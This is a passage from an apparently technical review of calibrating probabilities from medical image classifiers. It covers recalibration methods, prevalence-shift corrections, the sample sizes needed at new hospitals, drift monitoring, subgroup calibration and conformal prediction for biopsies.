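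Two calculations support this explanation. If 19% of the population were positive, and recall and specificity were the same as in the test, Platt scaling would have raised accuracy from about 84.0% to 84.9% instead of lowering it. The mismatch was also smaller for the parietal pattern, with about 30% positives in the fitting images and 45% in the test images. Averaged over the 13 networks, recall fell by 11 percentage points on the parietal pattern and by 20 on the mesangial pattern.

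The study does not show that temperature scaling is generally the better method. If the inference is right, the temperature-scaled networks would overestimate how often the mesangial pattern occurs in ordinary biopsies, and the enriched test set would partly hide this error. Fitting and testing on the same mix of cases as in the intended patients would avoid the problem. The next section gives the formula for adjusting probabilities when the mix changes.

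### Which method works best?

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of correction methods on nearly 2,000 model-dataset combinations. Most used tabular data, but 13 were two-class image problems. Eight of these were medical, with four networks classifying breast ultrasound images and four detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays.

The methods were ranked by how much each improved the Brier score. A correction that uses only the model's probabilities cannot make the model better at separating patients, so any improvement must come from calibration. If the correction gives similar probabilities to patients whose original probabilities differed, the Brier score gets worse, but ECE does not capture this loss.

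On the image problems, Platt scaling ranked first and beat more than 80% of the competing methods on average, while the uncorrected models beat fewer than 20%. This suggests that Platt scaling was not the problem in the renal study, but the exact ranking is uncertain because it rests on only 13 combinations of image data and model. On 832 combinations of tabular data and older models, no method consistently improved on the uncorrected probabilities.

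Histogram binning and other binning methods did well on ECE but often had worse Brier scores than the uncorrected model. Smooth corrections generally did better. Quadratic scaling and beta calibration, which matched Platt scaling overall, each add a third parameter to it. In quadratic scaling, this parameter multiplies the square of the logit. In beta calibration, it allows different adjustments at the low and high ends of the probability scale.

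The result of Platt scaling also depends on how the software applies it. The popular Python library scikit-learn applies the formula to the probability p instead of the logit, so q = σ(a × p + b). No choice of a and b leaves every probability unchanged, so this version distorts the probabilities of even a perfectly calibrated model. Berta and colleagues found that it made the older tabular models worse.

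With many classes, developers can still use a single temperature, or they can use matrix scaling, which uses a matrix to let each class's logit affect the others. For K classes, matrix scaling fits K × (K + 1) numbers, which is 56 for a skin classifier with seven diagnoses. In the benchmark, plain matrix scaling overfitted and barely improved on a single temperature.

Structured matrix scaling, which uses penalties to keep its extra parameters small unless the data support larger values, ranked first. On 20 multi-class image problems, including skin lesions and retinal scans, it beat about 95% of the other methods. For problems with three classes, correcting each class separately with a smooth curve did at least as well.

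The same methods work on confidence that a model states in its reply. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* applied them to vision-language models answering open questions about medical images. Average ECE fell from 0.419 to 0.042 with Platt scaling and 0.035 with isotonic regression. The best prompt change in one comparison reached only 0.356. Adaptive calibration error fell less, from 0.418 to about 0.10 with either method. Part of the gain may come from moving every answer's confidence close to the model's average accuracy.

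### Changing the training instead

Developers can also try to train the network so that its probabilities are calibrated. This lets them use every labelled image for training, which matters when images are scarce. But they have to retrain the network to change anything, and the method may distort the probabilities in a new way.

Label smoothing is the simplest example. In place of targets of 1 for malignant and 0 for benign, the network trains on softer ones, such as 0.95 and 0.05. This discourages the very large logits that cause overconfidence. But for a patient whose true risk is p, the loss is now lowest at

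q = 0.05 + 0.9 × p.

A patient with a 2% risk should then get a prediction of 6.8%, and a patient with no risk should get 5%. With a 5% biopsy threshold, a network that learned these targets perfectly would flag every patient for biopsy. Some researchers instead set the targets by how much pathologists agree on each image, which a later section discusses.

The focal loss has a similar bias towards 0.5, which is probably why it raised the ECE on lung scans in Gao and colleagues' study. *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (2025) found that the focal loss also gave worse calibration than no correction on one set of photographs, and that results for training-time methods depended heavily on the network's design.

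Auxiliary calibration losses penalise the gap between confidence and accuracy during training. *Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) tested such losses on networks that outline organs or tumours by labelling every pixel. Temperature scaling achieved calibration comparable to one of the losses and left the outlines unchanged. The paper still argues for the training losses, partly because they need no held-out images and partly because they can treat different regions of an image differently. *Calibration in One Go* (2026) builds the correction step itself into training, so it needs no separate calibration set.

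An ensemble trains several networks from different random starting points and averages their probabilities. If five networks give an image 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.70 and 0.45, the ensemble gives 0.81. Averaging lowers confidence most where the networks disagree, which is often where they make mistakes. It also multiplies the computation needed for training and use. An ensemble of networks that are each well calibrated tends to be underconfident, because it is more accurate than its members but gives less extreme probabilities, so it may need recalibration too.

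Bayesian networks average predictions over random draws of their weights, as in the variational inference that Dehghani and colleagues tried on polyps. In *Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026) trained such networks on three kinds of medical image and added a loss that penalises confident wrong predictions and uncertain correct ones. They also tried a correction with two temperatures, one for the more confident predictions and one for the rest.

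| Images | ECE with the added loss | ECE with the added loss and two temperatures |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.006 | 0.010 |
| Retinal photographs, full training set | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| Skin lesions | 0.093 | 0.075 |

On chest X-rays, ordinary temperature scaling gave the lowest ECE, 0.004. The two-temperature version made ECE worse because Xu and colleagues fitted it to a different target, a theoretical curve linking confidence to the spread of probability across the classes. All three ECE values are tiny, and even a perfectly calibrated network would have an ECE of a few thousandths by chance. The images of pneumonia, COVID-19 and healthy lungs came from different public collections, so the network may have learned to recognise the collection. The researchers say they cannot exclude such effects.

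On retinal and skin images, the networks remained clearly miscalibrated despite the Bayesian training, the added loss and the correction. Xu and colleagues used only one random seed and reported ECE only for networks trained with the added loss, so the study cannot show whether that loss improved calibration. For the skin images, they also weighted the training loss by class, which can shift the probabilities in one direction, and temperature scaling cannot undo such a shift.

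Ray and Srivastava (2026), in *VOLTA*, compared their own design with ten other methods on small photographs. VOLTA passes an image through a network pretrained on ImageNet, compares the result with one learned reference point per class, and then applies temperature scaling. Its ECE on CIFAR-10 was 0.010. A conventional network with temperature scaling scored 0.027, and two methods that used the same kind of network without correcting its probabilities scored 0.041 and 0.045. An approximate Bayesian method that averages over sampled weights scored 0.094, worse than no correction.

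The comparison was uneven because VOLTA started from ImageNet features, while the other methods trained small networks from scratch. It also left out ensembles, label smoothing and focal loss, and used no medical images.

Ray and Srivastava tried four extra losses meant to improve how the network represents images, and dropping any one of them made no significant difference to accuracy or ECE. The full model's ECE was 0.024 in this experiment, more than twice the headline figure. Fixing the temperature that the network normally learns lowered the ECE to 0.007, while removing temperature scaling raised it to 0.039. These results suggest that extra losses are often unnecessary, but they do not show which temperature adjustment a network needs.

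### When is a simple correction enough?

Fitting one or two parameters is usually enough to correct the probabilities if the model ranks patients well and its reliability diagram shows a regular error. If the positive-class plot is above the diagonal at low predictions, below it at high ones and crosses near 0.5, a single temperature fits that shape. If the plot stays on one side of the diagonal or crosses it elsewhere, the correction needs an intercept, and the held-out cases must have the same mix of disease as the intended patients. If the curve is more irregular, isotonic regression or a smooth curve is justified only with many hundreds of held-out cases, including enough positives. With fewer cases, developers can use cross-validation, which uses each case for both fitting and testing, in different rounds.

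A correction based only on the score cannot fix errors that differ between patients with the same score. Suppose a model gives 0.30 to patients from two scanners, and the true risk is 0.20 on one and 0.40 on the other. Every method in this section that uses only the score would give both groups the same new number, most likely 0.30 if the groups are the same size. Developers can fit a separate correction for each scanner if they have enough cases from both. Otherwise they need to retrain the model on images that allow it to distinguish the two groups.

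## Does calibration survive a move to another hospital?

Calibration often fails after a move, even when the model ranks patients as well at the new hospital as it did at the old one. Any of three things may have changed:

- **Prevalence.** A cancer centre sees far more cancer than a screening clinic.
- **Image appearance.** Scanners, tissue stains and patients differ between hospitals, so the same disease can look different.
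- **The definition of the label.** One hospital may call a lesion malignant only after a biopsy, while another relies on a radiologist's report.

If only the prevalence has changed, a short formula corrects the probabilities. Correcting for changes in image appearance or in how cases are labelled usually requires labelled cases from the new hospital.

### Correcting for prevalence

Bayes' theorem splits the odds of disease into two factors. For an image x and a prevalence π,

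odds of disease given x = [P(x | disease) / P(x | no disease)] × [π / (1 − π)].

The first factor, the likelihood ratio, is how much more often such an image comes from a patient with the disease than from one without it. Suppose that patients with the disease produce the same range of images at both hospitals, and so do patients without it. The likelihood ratio is then the same at both, and only the prevalence changes, from π to π′. Dividing the new odds by the old odds cancels the likelihood ratio, which gives

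new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)].

Developers might calibrate a model on slides of which half are malignant, and a clinic might then use it on patients of whom 1% have cancer. A predicted probability of 0.90 means odds of 9. The prevalence odds fall from 1 to 1/99, so the odds for that prediction fall from 9 to 1/11, which is a probability of 1/12, or about 0.08.

Counting patients gives the same answer. In a set where half the cases are malignant, odds of 9 mean that the score is nine times as common in patients with cancer as in those without. Suppose 9% of patients with cancer get this score and 1% of the others do. Of 10,000 patients at the clinic, 100 have cancer, and 9 of them get the score, as do 99 of the 9,900 without cancer. So 9 of the 108 patients with this score, or about 8%, have cancer.

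A prevalence correction adds the same number to every logit, which temperature scaling cannot do. In *RCAF for patient-level thyroid ultrasound malignancy prediction under leakage-free evaluation and calibration*, 26.1% of the development patients and 47.8% of the test patients had malignancies, so a temperature fitted on the first group did not suit the second. For this change in prevalence, the correction multiplies the odds by 2.6, which raises a probability of 0.30 to 0.53. A prevalence correction lowered the ECE in the study, overall and for the malignant class.

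The π in the formula has to be the disease mix that the model's probabilities reflect, which may not be the prevalence in its training data. In *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026) tested a public model that reads electrocardiograms, not images, on 45,878 patients at a hospital that was not in its training data. The prevalence of the eleven heart conditions it predicts ranged from 0.6% to 22.4%, but the average predicted probability for each was between 28% and 42%.

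The same mismatch between predictions and prevalence appeared on the model's own test set, so the move was not the cause. Based on its output layer, the model's probabilities seemed to suit an even mix of positives and negatives. Otabor and colleagues therefore used π = 0.5 and set π′ to each condition's prevalence in the training data, which required no outcomes from the new hospital. After this correction, the average prediction for aortic stenosis, which 5.1% of patients had, fell from 0.40 to 0.05. Across all twelve outputs, the average gap between mean prediction and prevalence fell from 0.27 to 0.02.

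The correction worked less well for some conditions. Right ventricular dysfunction affected 5.8% of patients, but the corrected predictions still averaged 11.3%. For fluid around the heart, which affected 0.6%, the corrected probabilities had a worse Brier score than predicting the local prevalence for every patient. Platt scaling on local outcomes fixed both problems. Both conditions were rarer at the new hospital than at the original one, so using the local prevalence as π′ would have removed part of the error.

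Adjusting a classifier for the local prevalence does not always improve its fit. In *Assessing generalizability of a dengue classifier across multiple datasets*, the model used clinical data instead of images, and adjusting for the true prevalence in the test data improved the fit in 20 of 28 pairings of training and test sets.

The formula fails when images of patients with the disease, or of those without it, look different at the new hospital. Cancers found by screening tend to be smaller than those in patients referred with symptoms. If 4.5% of the clinic's cancer patients got the score in the example above, instead of 9%, the true probability would be about 0.04, half of what the formula gives. Patients without cancer can differ too, since many of those at a referral hospital have a suspicious lump.

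### Estimating prevalence without labels

A new hospital may not know its prevalence. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment*, studied 30 medical image classification tasks. They found that ignoring a change in prevalence could severely harm calibration, the choice of decision threshold and the assessment of performance, but that they could reliably estimate the new prevalence without new labels and use it to adjust the classifier.

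The simplest estimator of prevalence at a new hospital uses the share of patients the model flags. Suppose a model detects 90% of cancers at its original hospital and wrongly flags 10% of patients without cancer. If those rates hold at a hospital with prevalence π′, the model should flag 0.9π′ + 0.1(1 − π′) of patients. If it flags 18%, the estimate of π′ is 10%.

This works only if the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same. If a new scanner raises the false-alarm rate to 20% and the prevalence is still 10%, the model flags 27% of patients, and the same calculation gives a prevalence of 21%. The hospital would then raise every probability when it should lower many of them. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) reports this kind of error in models that recognise dividing cells, tested on tissue images from a scanner they had not seen. Label-free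 estimates of prevalence followed the models' shifted rate of positive answers and exaggerated the shift.

The opposite approach assumes that prevalence is the same and attributes any change in the scores to the scanner. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* introduced one such method, which realigns the scores from a new scanner with those from the old one. Its developers warn against using it when the cause of the shift is unknown. The study of dividing cells shows why. The table gives the F1 score for one of the study's two networks. F1 combines the share of dividing cells found with the share of positive answers that were right.

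| Share of dividing cells on the new scanner | F1 without correction | F1 after realigning the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Natural share | 0.725 | 0.760 |
| 0.2 | 0.609 | 0.566 |
| 0.6 | 0.784 | 0.771 |

Between 32% and 45% of the cells from the original scanners were dividing. Realignment makes the model flag about the same share of cells as dividing on the new scanner, which is too many when only 20% are dividing and too few when 60% are.

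A similar problem could affect the method that Vanchhay and colleagues used on stomach slides, which subtracts each hospital's average image features from every slide. Estimating a new hospital's average from ten unlabelled slides gave an AUROC within 0.001 of the value with all slides. But the share of malignant slides ranged from 29% to 49% across the five hospitals, so the averages probably differ partly because of cancer, and subtracting them may remove some of the cancer signal. The gains in AUROC were small and inconsistent.

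### When the images look different

Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, noted that recalibration methods fitted on familiar images can be up to ten times worse on shifted images, leaving networks highly overconfident. They proposed lowering the confidence for images whose features are far from those of the training images, which helped on artificially damaged photographs.

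Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested the distance-based remedy and many others on more realistic shifts. They trained 420 models for eight tasks, four of them medical: mammograms from different scanners, chest X-rays and retinal photographs from different hospitals, and lymph node tissue with different stains. The distance-based remedy substantially improved calibration on mammograms but worsened it in some tests on lymph node tissue.

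Models that started from a foundation model (a large network pretrained on a broad collection of images) were better calibrated than models trained from scratch, both on images like the training data and on images that differed from it. After recalibration, no special training loss consistently beat ordinary log loss.

The researchers also added photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the cases used to fit the temperature. There were about a tenth as many of these as ordinary calibration images. Adding them improved calibration after a shift on all eight tasks, but on several it worsened calibration on the original kind of image. A likely reason is that no answer to a texture photograph is right, so including them in the fit lowers the model's confidence. This improves calibration where accuracy has dropped but worsens it elsewhere, as in Hekler and colleagues' corruption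 tests.

The textures often made calibration worse for ensembles. Applying ordinary temperature scaling to each network before averaging gave the best results after a shift.

### The PRISM benchmark

None of those medical tasks shows the effect of a changed label, and two changed the scanner and the prevalence together. Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, tested a change in appearance alone, then a change in both appearance and label. The benchmark covers eight foundation models, most of them built for pathology. Koyun kept each model fixed and trained a logistic regression, called a "probe", on the features the model computes from small tissue images.

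The main experiment used six datasets with 2 to 18 classes and trained models on 1%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the available labels. It ran each of the 288 combinations of model, dataset and label fraction three times. ECE measures the calibration of the positive-class probability on the two-class datasets and of top-label confidence on the others.

The probes were underconfident in 252 of the 288 combinations, whereas studies of deep networks usually find overconfidence. Koyun attributes this to strong regularisation, which keeps the probes' logits small.

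With 1% of the labels on an 18-class breast dataset, temperature scaling cut one model's ECE from 0.465 to 0.020, but it did not reduce ECE in 49 of the 288 combinations. Most of these were on three datasets, including one of bowel polyps where 1% of the labels meant only 18 training images. On that dataset, every probe assigned more than 99% of the test images to the same class.

With all the labels, models with a higher AUROC tended to be better calibrated after temperature scaling (rank correlation 0.52). With 1% of the labels, this relationship disappeared (−0.24, with an interval that included zero). CLIP, trained on general images from the web, had the lowest AUROC but the best ECE on three datasets. On one of them it made the same prediction for 92% of the images, so its low ECE mostly reflects how little it separated them.

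Koyun then trained probes on one source of images and tested them on another. The first tests used lymph node images from five hospitals, giving 20 pairs of training and test hospitals. All five used the same definition of tumour, and Koyun made every hospital's sample half tumour, so only the scanner, stain and patients differed. A second set of four pairs also changed what "positive" meant. In one, Koyun trained the probe to recognise a type of precancerous polyp and tested it on detecting tumour in lymph nodes.

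| | Same label, different hospital | Different label |
|---|---|---|
| Average AUROC on the new images, all labels | 0.885 to 0.996, depending on the model | About 0.50 |
| Combinations of model and pair where more source labels raised ECE | 10 of 160 | 28 of 32 |
| Average change in ECE with more source labels | −0.149 | +0.082 |
| Cases where a temperature fitted at the source raised ECE | 16% | 61% |

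When two hospitals shared a label, training on more images from the first nearly always improved calibration at the second. When the label changed, more training images usually made calibration worse. For GigaPath, a pathology model, the ECE on lymph nodes rose from 0.243 to 0.462 as the number of labelled polyps grew. Its AUROC on lymph nodes was 0.487 with all the labels, no better than chance. A probe trained on few labels gives cautious probabilities, which are not far wrong when it can't separate the classes. More labels make the probe more confident without improving its predictions. Weakening the regularisation, which lets the probe fit its source more closely, made the effect larger.

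A temperature fitted at the source hospital probably does harm in the same way. If the probe is underconfident on the source images, the fitted temperature is below 1, which raises its confidence even on new images that it classifies no better than chance.

Koyun found that the effect of extra labels changed direction at a transfer AUROC of about 0.85. More source labels raised ECE in 35 of 40 combinations of model and pair below that value, but in 3 of 152 above it. The exact threshold rests on little evidence, because 32 of the 40 combinations below it came from pairs with different labels, and the other eight all used CLIP. Koyun describes the link as an association in these settings, not a general rule. Still, if calibration at a new hospital gets worse as developers add training labels from the old one, they should check whether the model works there at all.

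The calibration rankings depend on the strength of the probe's regularisation, which Koyun kept constant. Across five strengths on three of the datasets, the models' AUROC rankings were stable, with an average rank agreement of 0.82 (1 means the same order). For ECE before temperature scaling, the agreement was 0.02, so the rankings at different strengths were essentially unrelated. The contrast between using 1% and 100% of the labels also shrank with weaker regularisation and reversed with stronger regularisation. These results therefore cannot show which foundation model is best calibrated.

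The good results between hospitals apply only to samples that are half tumour, so a real hospital would also need the prevalence correction. The new hospital affected ECE about twice as much as the training hospital did, which is a reason to measure calibration at each new site.

### When everything changes at once

Gabbualoy, Phasukkit and Tungjitkusolmun (2026), in *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography*, trained five models on American mammograms, 40% of which were malignant, and tested them on Chinese, Indian and British collections, which were 70%, 23% and 16% malignant respectively. The collections also differed in their detectors, patients and source of diagnoses. AUROC fell by 0.165 to 0.320.

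One model had an ECE of 0.40 on the Chinese images. A temperature fitted on the American images lowered it to 0.35, and the improvements elsewhere were between 0.01 and 0.05. The fitted temperatures were all above 1, between 1.38 and 2.11, so they moved every probability towards 0.5. Correcting for the change in prevalence from 40% to 70% would instead multiply the odds by 3.5, raising a probability of 0.30 to 0.60. The researchers leave this correction to future work.

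Recalibration would not make every model useful. One had an AUROC of 0.504 on the Chinese images, so its scores barely distinguished patients with cancer from those without it. After perfect recalibration, it would give nearly every patient a cancer probability of about 0.70.

### Recalibrating with local cases

The most direct solution is to collect labelled cases at the new hospital and refit the intercept, the temperature or both. Refitting the intercept corrects the average predicted risk whatever caused the error, whereas the prevalence formula is valid only if the error comes from a change in prevalence.

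*Reducing prostate biopsies and magnetic resonance imaging with prostate cancer risk stratification* (Davik, Remmers and colleagues, 2022) tests the calibration of two risk calculators on 303 men at a Norwegian hospital who had had an MRI scan and a biopsy. The calculator without MRI results badly understated the risk of significant cancer. Its calibration intercept was 1.44, so the true odds were e^1.44, or about 4.2, times the predicted odds. A man with a predicted risk of 10% had an actual risk of about 32%. Refitting the intercept corrected this.

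The calculator that used MRI results had an intercept of −0.09, and the researchers left it unchanged. They called it perfectly calibrated, but a sample of 303 men is too small to show that. The interval for the intercept ran from −0.40 to 0.21, so the true odds could have been from 0.67 to 1.23 times the predicted odds.

How many cases does a new hospital need? For a calibrated model, the standard error of the intercept is

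1 / √(Σ p̂(1 − p̂)),

where the sum runs over the local cases. This is never smaller than 1/√(nπ′(1 − π′)) for n cases, which gives a minimum sample size. To estimate the odds to within a factor of about 1.3 (an interval of ±0.28 on the intercept), a hospital needs at least the following numbers.

| Local prevalence | Minimum cases | Positive cases among them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 196 | 98 |
| 10% | 544 | 54 |
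| 1% | 4,949 | 49 |

A model that separates patients well needs more cases, because a confident prediction that proves right adds little information about the intercept. In simulations at a prevalence of 50%, Davik and colleagues found that this precision requires about 300 cases. The same 300 cases would give the slope to within about ±0.25, which corresponds to a temperature between 0.8 and 1.3 if the true value is 1.

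Fitting a temperature on very few images can do more harm than good. When Koyun used only 30 images, 47% of the fitted temperatures hit a limit of the allowed range, 0.1 to 10.

For a rare disease, a hospital can save labelling effort by collecting all the positive cases and only some of the negative ones. The refitted probabilities then reflect the prevalence in this enriched sample, and the prevalence formula converts them to the hospital's own prevalence. Skipping this conversion would recreate the mismatch that probably spoiled Platt scaling in the renal biopsy study.

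Local labels can also be unrepresentative, because hospitals usually learn the true diagnosis only for patients who have a biopsy. Davik and colleagues had to exclude 72 men who had an MRI scan but no biopsy. Doctors had presumably judged many of these men to be at low risk, so the 41% rate of significant cancer applies to men chosen for biopsy, not to everyone scanned. If the model helps decide who gets a biopsy, the hospital may never discover its errors among patients with low scores.

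A single correction may also not suit every group of patients, as with the two scanners in the previous section. Otabor and colleagues found that the calibration slope for the probability of having any of the heart conditions was 0.91 in patients under 65 and 0.79 in those aged 80 or over. A calibrated model has a slope of 1, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme.

### Watching for drift

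A calibration correction can go out of date when the hospital buys a new scanner, changes its referral rules or starts treating a different mix of patients. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) proposes a cumulative sum chart, a tool from industrial quality control, and tests it on an image classifier. The chart adds up evidence of miscalibration case by case and raises an alarm when the total passes a set level.

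A common form of the chart, from work by Steiner and colleagues on surgical results, looks for a specific change, such as a doubling of the true odds. For each patient with predicted risk p̂, it adds

y × ln 2 − ln(1 + p̂),

where y is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and it resets to zero whenever the total becomes negative. A patient with a predicted risk of 10% adds 0.60 if the disease is present and subtracts 0.10 if it is absent. While the model is calibrated, the total tends to drift back to zero. If the odds have doubled, it rises by about 0.03 per patient on average, so it takes roughly 130 patients to reach an alarm level of 4. At a predicted risk of 1%, it takes about 1,000.

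The chart needs true diagnoses, which can arrive months later. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to detect and correct failing models, describes another method that needs them. This method updates the calibration curve as outcomes arrive, flags drift when the error exceeds a threshold, and selects recent stable data for recalibration. The review also describes a method that doesn't need diagnoses and estimates calibration from summaries of the new patients, such as their average risk score. These summaries give an earlier warning, but a higher average risk could mean sicker patients or a new scanner.

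Checking a model's inputs can help find the cause of poor calibration. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model that Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, uses to predict hospital admissions from patient records. In mid-2023, the monitoring system detected a shift in the values of one blood test. The team reran the model on past data, with and without correcting those values, to see how the shift affected its predictions. For images, the equivalent would be to track brightness, scanner model and image quality.

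*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes how a hospital can build such checks into its imaging system. A new model first runs in "silent mode", processing real scans without showing doctors the results. The platform then records every input, output and model version, collects doctors' corrections, and tracks calibration by age, sex, ethnicity and scanning protocol. Because the local predictions from the silent period have not influenced who gets a biopsy, they are better suited to the first recalibration than anything the hospital can collect later.

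## What does a calibrated probability say about one patient, and about the model?

A calibrated probability of 0.70 means that about 70% of the patients who receive it have the disease, but an individual patient's risk may be higher or lower. For example, half of these patients might come from a group in which 50% have the disease and half from a group in which 90% do, which averages 70%. If doctors treat only patients with a predicted probability above 80%, they will treat none of these patients, including the half from the higher-risk group.

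The 50% and 90% are also group frequencies, but for smaller groups of patients who share an extra feature, such as age or a pattern in the image. A patient belongs to many such groups, each with its own frequency. Luo, Bhatnagar and colleagues note in *Local Calibration* (2021) that the reliability of an individual prediction is, in general, impossible to measure.

*Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives a more extreme example. A calibrated classifier assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a group of people, but everyone in one part of the group has cancer and only 20% of the rest do. The paper studies the error that such mixtures add, called the grouping loss. For the Brier score, it is the variance of the true frequencies among patients with the same score. In the first example, the frequencies of 0.50 and 0.90 each differ from the score of 0.70 by 0.20, so the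 grouping loss is 0.04. This is the difference between the expected Brier score when everyone is given 0.70, which is 0.21, and when each group is given its own frequency, which is 0.17.

A reliability diagram cannot show this grouping loss, and a correction based only on the score cannot reduce it. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound by dividing patients with similar scores into regions according to their image features. If a group scored at 0.70 splits into two equal-sized regions with frequencies of 0.60 and 0.80, the loss is at least 0.01. It may be larger because patients within each region may also have different probabilities. They found grouping loss in pretrained image and language networks, especially on data that differed from the training data.

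### Opposite errors in two groups of patients

Giving the same probability to patients with different risks does the most harm when doctors could have checked what separates those patients, such as age. In this invented example, a model gives each of 1,000 patients, half of them younger and half older, one of only two probabilities.

| Predicted probability | Younger patients with cancer | Older patients with cancer | All patients with cancer |
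|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 4 of 400 (0.01) | 28 of 400 (0.07) | 32 of 800 (0.04) |
| 0.70 | 50 of 100 (0.50) | 90 of 100 (0.90) | 140 of 200 (0.70) |

The ECE is 0 over all patients but 0.064 within each age group, because the model overestimates risk for younger patients and underestimates it for older ones. At a 5% biopsy threshold, the 400 older patients with a score of 0.04 don't get a biopsy, and doctors miss 28 cancers. If each missed cancer again counts as 19 needless biopsies, the harm equals 28 × 19 = 532 needless biopsies, compared with 372 if all 400 patients had a biopsy.

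The remedy is to draw a separate reliability diagram for each group. In 2018, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues extended the idea to multicalibration, which requires calibration in every subgroup that an efficient algorithm could identify. In practice, the number of cases limits these checks. Among the 400 older patients, the model predicts 16 cancers and there are 28, an excess of about three standard deviations. With 100 such patients, it would predict 4 and there would be 7, which could easily be chance. Testing 20 subgroups at the 5% level also produces one false alarm on average, even for a perfectly calibrated model.

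Checking reliability by hospital or by finding alone can miss combinations of the two where a model is unreliable. *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) estimated how often vision-language models agreed with reference labels at three institutions, and found that reliability varied by the combination of institution and finding. A model might do well on one finding at the first hospital and badly at the second, with the reverse for another finding, so the averages for each hospital and each finding look fine.

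In most comparisons, the most accurate estimates came from counting agreements within each combination and pulling small counts towards a common average. This method had a mean calibration error of 0.054, compared with 0.114 for a model built from institution, finding and interaction terms. The paper calls the result exploratory because the study included only three institutions.

### Measures for a single case

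Several researchers have tried to estimate the reliability of each prediction. Cabitza (2026) proposes two measures in *Calibration-informed metrics for instance-level predictive reliability in medical AI*. The local predictive value is the share of correct predictions among past cases with similar confidence. The credible predictive value combines that share with the model's overall predictive value, which makes the estimate more stable when there are few similar cases.

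For example, suppose the model gives a new biopsy patch a score of 0.70 and so calls it malignant. Of the 200 patches from the earlier sections, 20 scored between 0.6 and 0.8, and 10 of those were malignant, so the local predictive value is 0.50. The model called 80 of the 200 patches malignant, and 54 of them were, so the overall predictive value is 0.675. If the overall value counts as much as 20 extra patches, 13.5 of them malignant, the credible predictive value is (10 + 13.5)/40, or about 0.59, with a plausible range of roughly 0.43 to 0.73.

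A doctor can use local predictive values more easily than a raw score of 0.70. But a local predictive value is essentially the height of the reliability diagram at a given score, so two patients with the same score always get the same value. It corrects the score for miscalibration but doesn't distinguish a patient whose risk is 0.50 from one with the same score whose risk is 0.90.

An earlier index from the same group has the same limit. Famiglini, Campagner and Cabitza (2023), in *Towards a Rigorous Calibration Assessment Framework*, score each bin by its distance from the diagonal relative to the largest distance possible there:

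local index = 1 − |f_b − p_b| / max(p_b, 1 − p_b)

An index of 1 means perfect calibration. For the patches, the bin near 0.50 has a gap of 0.15 and scores 0.70, while the bin near 0.70 has a gap of 0.20 and scores 0.71. The scores are close because the index measures each gap relative to the largest one possible, which is 0.50 for a prediction of 0.50 and 0.70 for a prediction of 0.70. The index shows which parts of the probability scale are miscalibrated, and in which direction, even when the errors would cancel in a global score.

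A measure needs information beyond the score to distinguish patients with the same score. Luo and colleagues average over past cases with similar confidence and similar image features, as computed by a pretrained network. This makes the estimate more specific to the individual patient, but stricter similarity criteria leave fewer cases to average, so the estimate is noisier.

In *When Foundation Models Disagree*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran five pathology foundation models on each slide and lowered the confidence when the models disagreed about the diagnosis or when predictions varied across parts of the slide. On all seven of their classification tasks, this confidence ranked correct answers above wrong ones better than any single model or a plain average of the five. It also had the lowest ECE on six, but the plain average was better calibrated on kidney slides. Shen and colleagues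 suggest that users who need literal probabilities may still have to recalibrate.

If the goal is to send doubtful cases to a doctor, it is enough to rank cases by how likely they are to be wrong. *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* tested this on 310 cases in which a network classified the contents of virus particles used in gene therapy. Recalibration alone raised accuracy only from 83.2% to 83.5%. Setting aside the least reliable 34.5% of cases for human review caught 72.5% of the errors and left an error rate of 6.9% among the rest. By these figures, reviewers would see 107 cases, 37 of them misclassified.

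The paper's reliability score, presented as a measure for individual cases, depends only on the calibrated probability of the top-ranked class and always rises with it. The method therefore sets aside exactly the same cases as a simple cut-off on top-label confidence would.

### Prediction sets for prostate biopsies

Conformal prediction gives a set of answers instead of a single one, and the set is larger when the prediction is more uncertain. Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, applied it to a network that analyses prostate biopsies. They kept 837 labelled biopsies out of training, 471 benign and 366 with cancer.

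For each possible label, the method compares the new biopsy with the held-out biopsies that really had that label. Suppose the network gives a new biopsy a 0.03 probability of being benign, and 5 of the 471 benign held-out biopsies got a lower probability, a share of about 0.011. At a confidence level of 95%, the method drops any label whose share is 0.05 or less, so it drops "benign" and answers "cancer". At 99.9%, the cut-off is 0.001, so "benign" stays. The answer is then "benign or cancer", and the biopsy goes to a pathologist.

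If new patients come from the same population as the held-out ones, the prediction set contains the right label at least as often as the chosen confidence level. For each possible label, Olsson and colleagues compared a new biopsy only with held-out cases that had that label, so the guarantee applies separately to benign and cancerous biopsies. They used a 99.9% confidence level for detecting cancer.

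| 794 biopsies from the original laboratory | Errors | Sent to a pathologist |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 14 | 0 |
| With conformal prediction | 1 | 175 (22%) |

The network was right on at least 161 of the 175 biopsies sent for review, so most of the extra work confirmed a correct answer.

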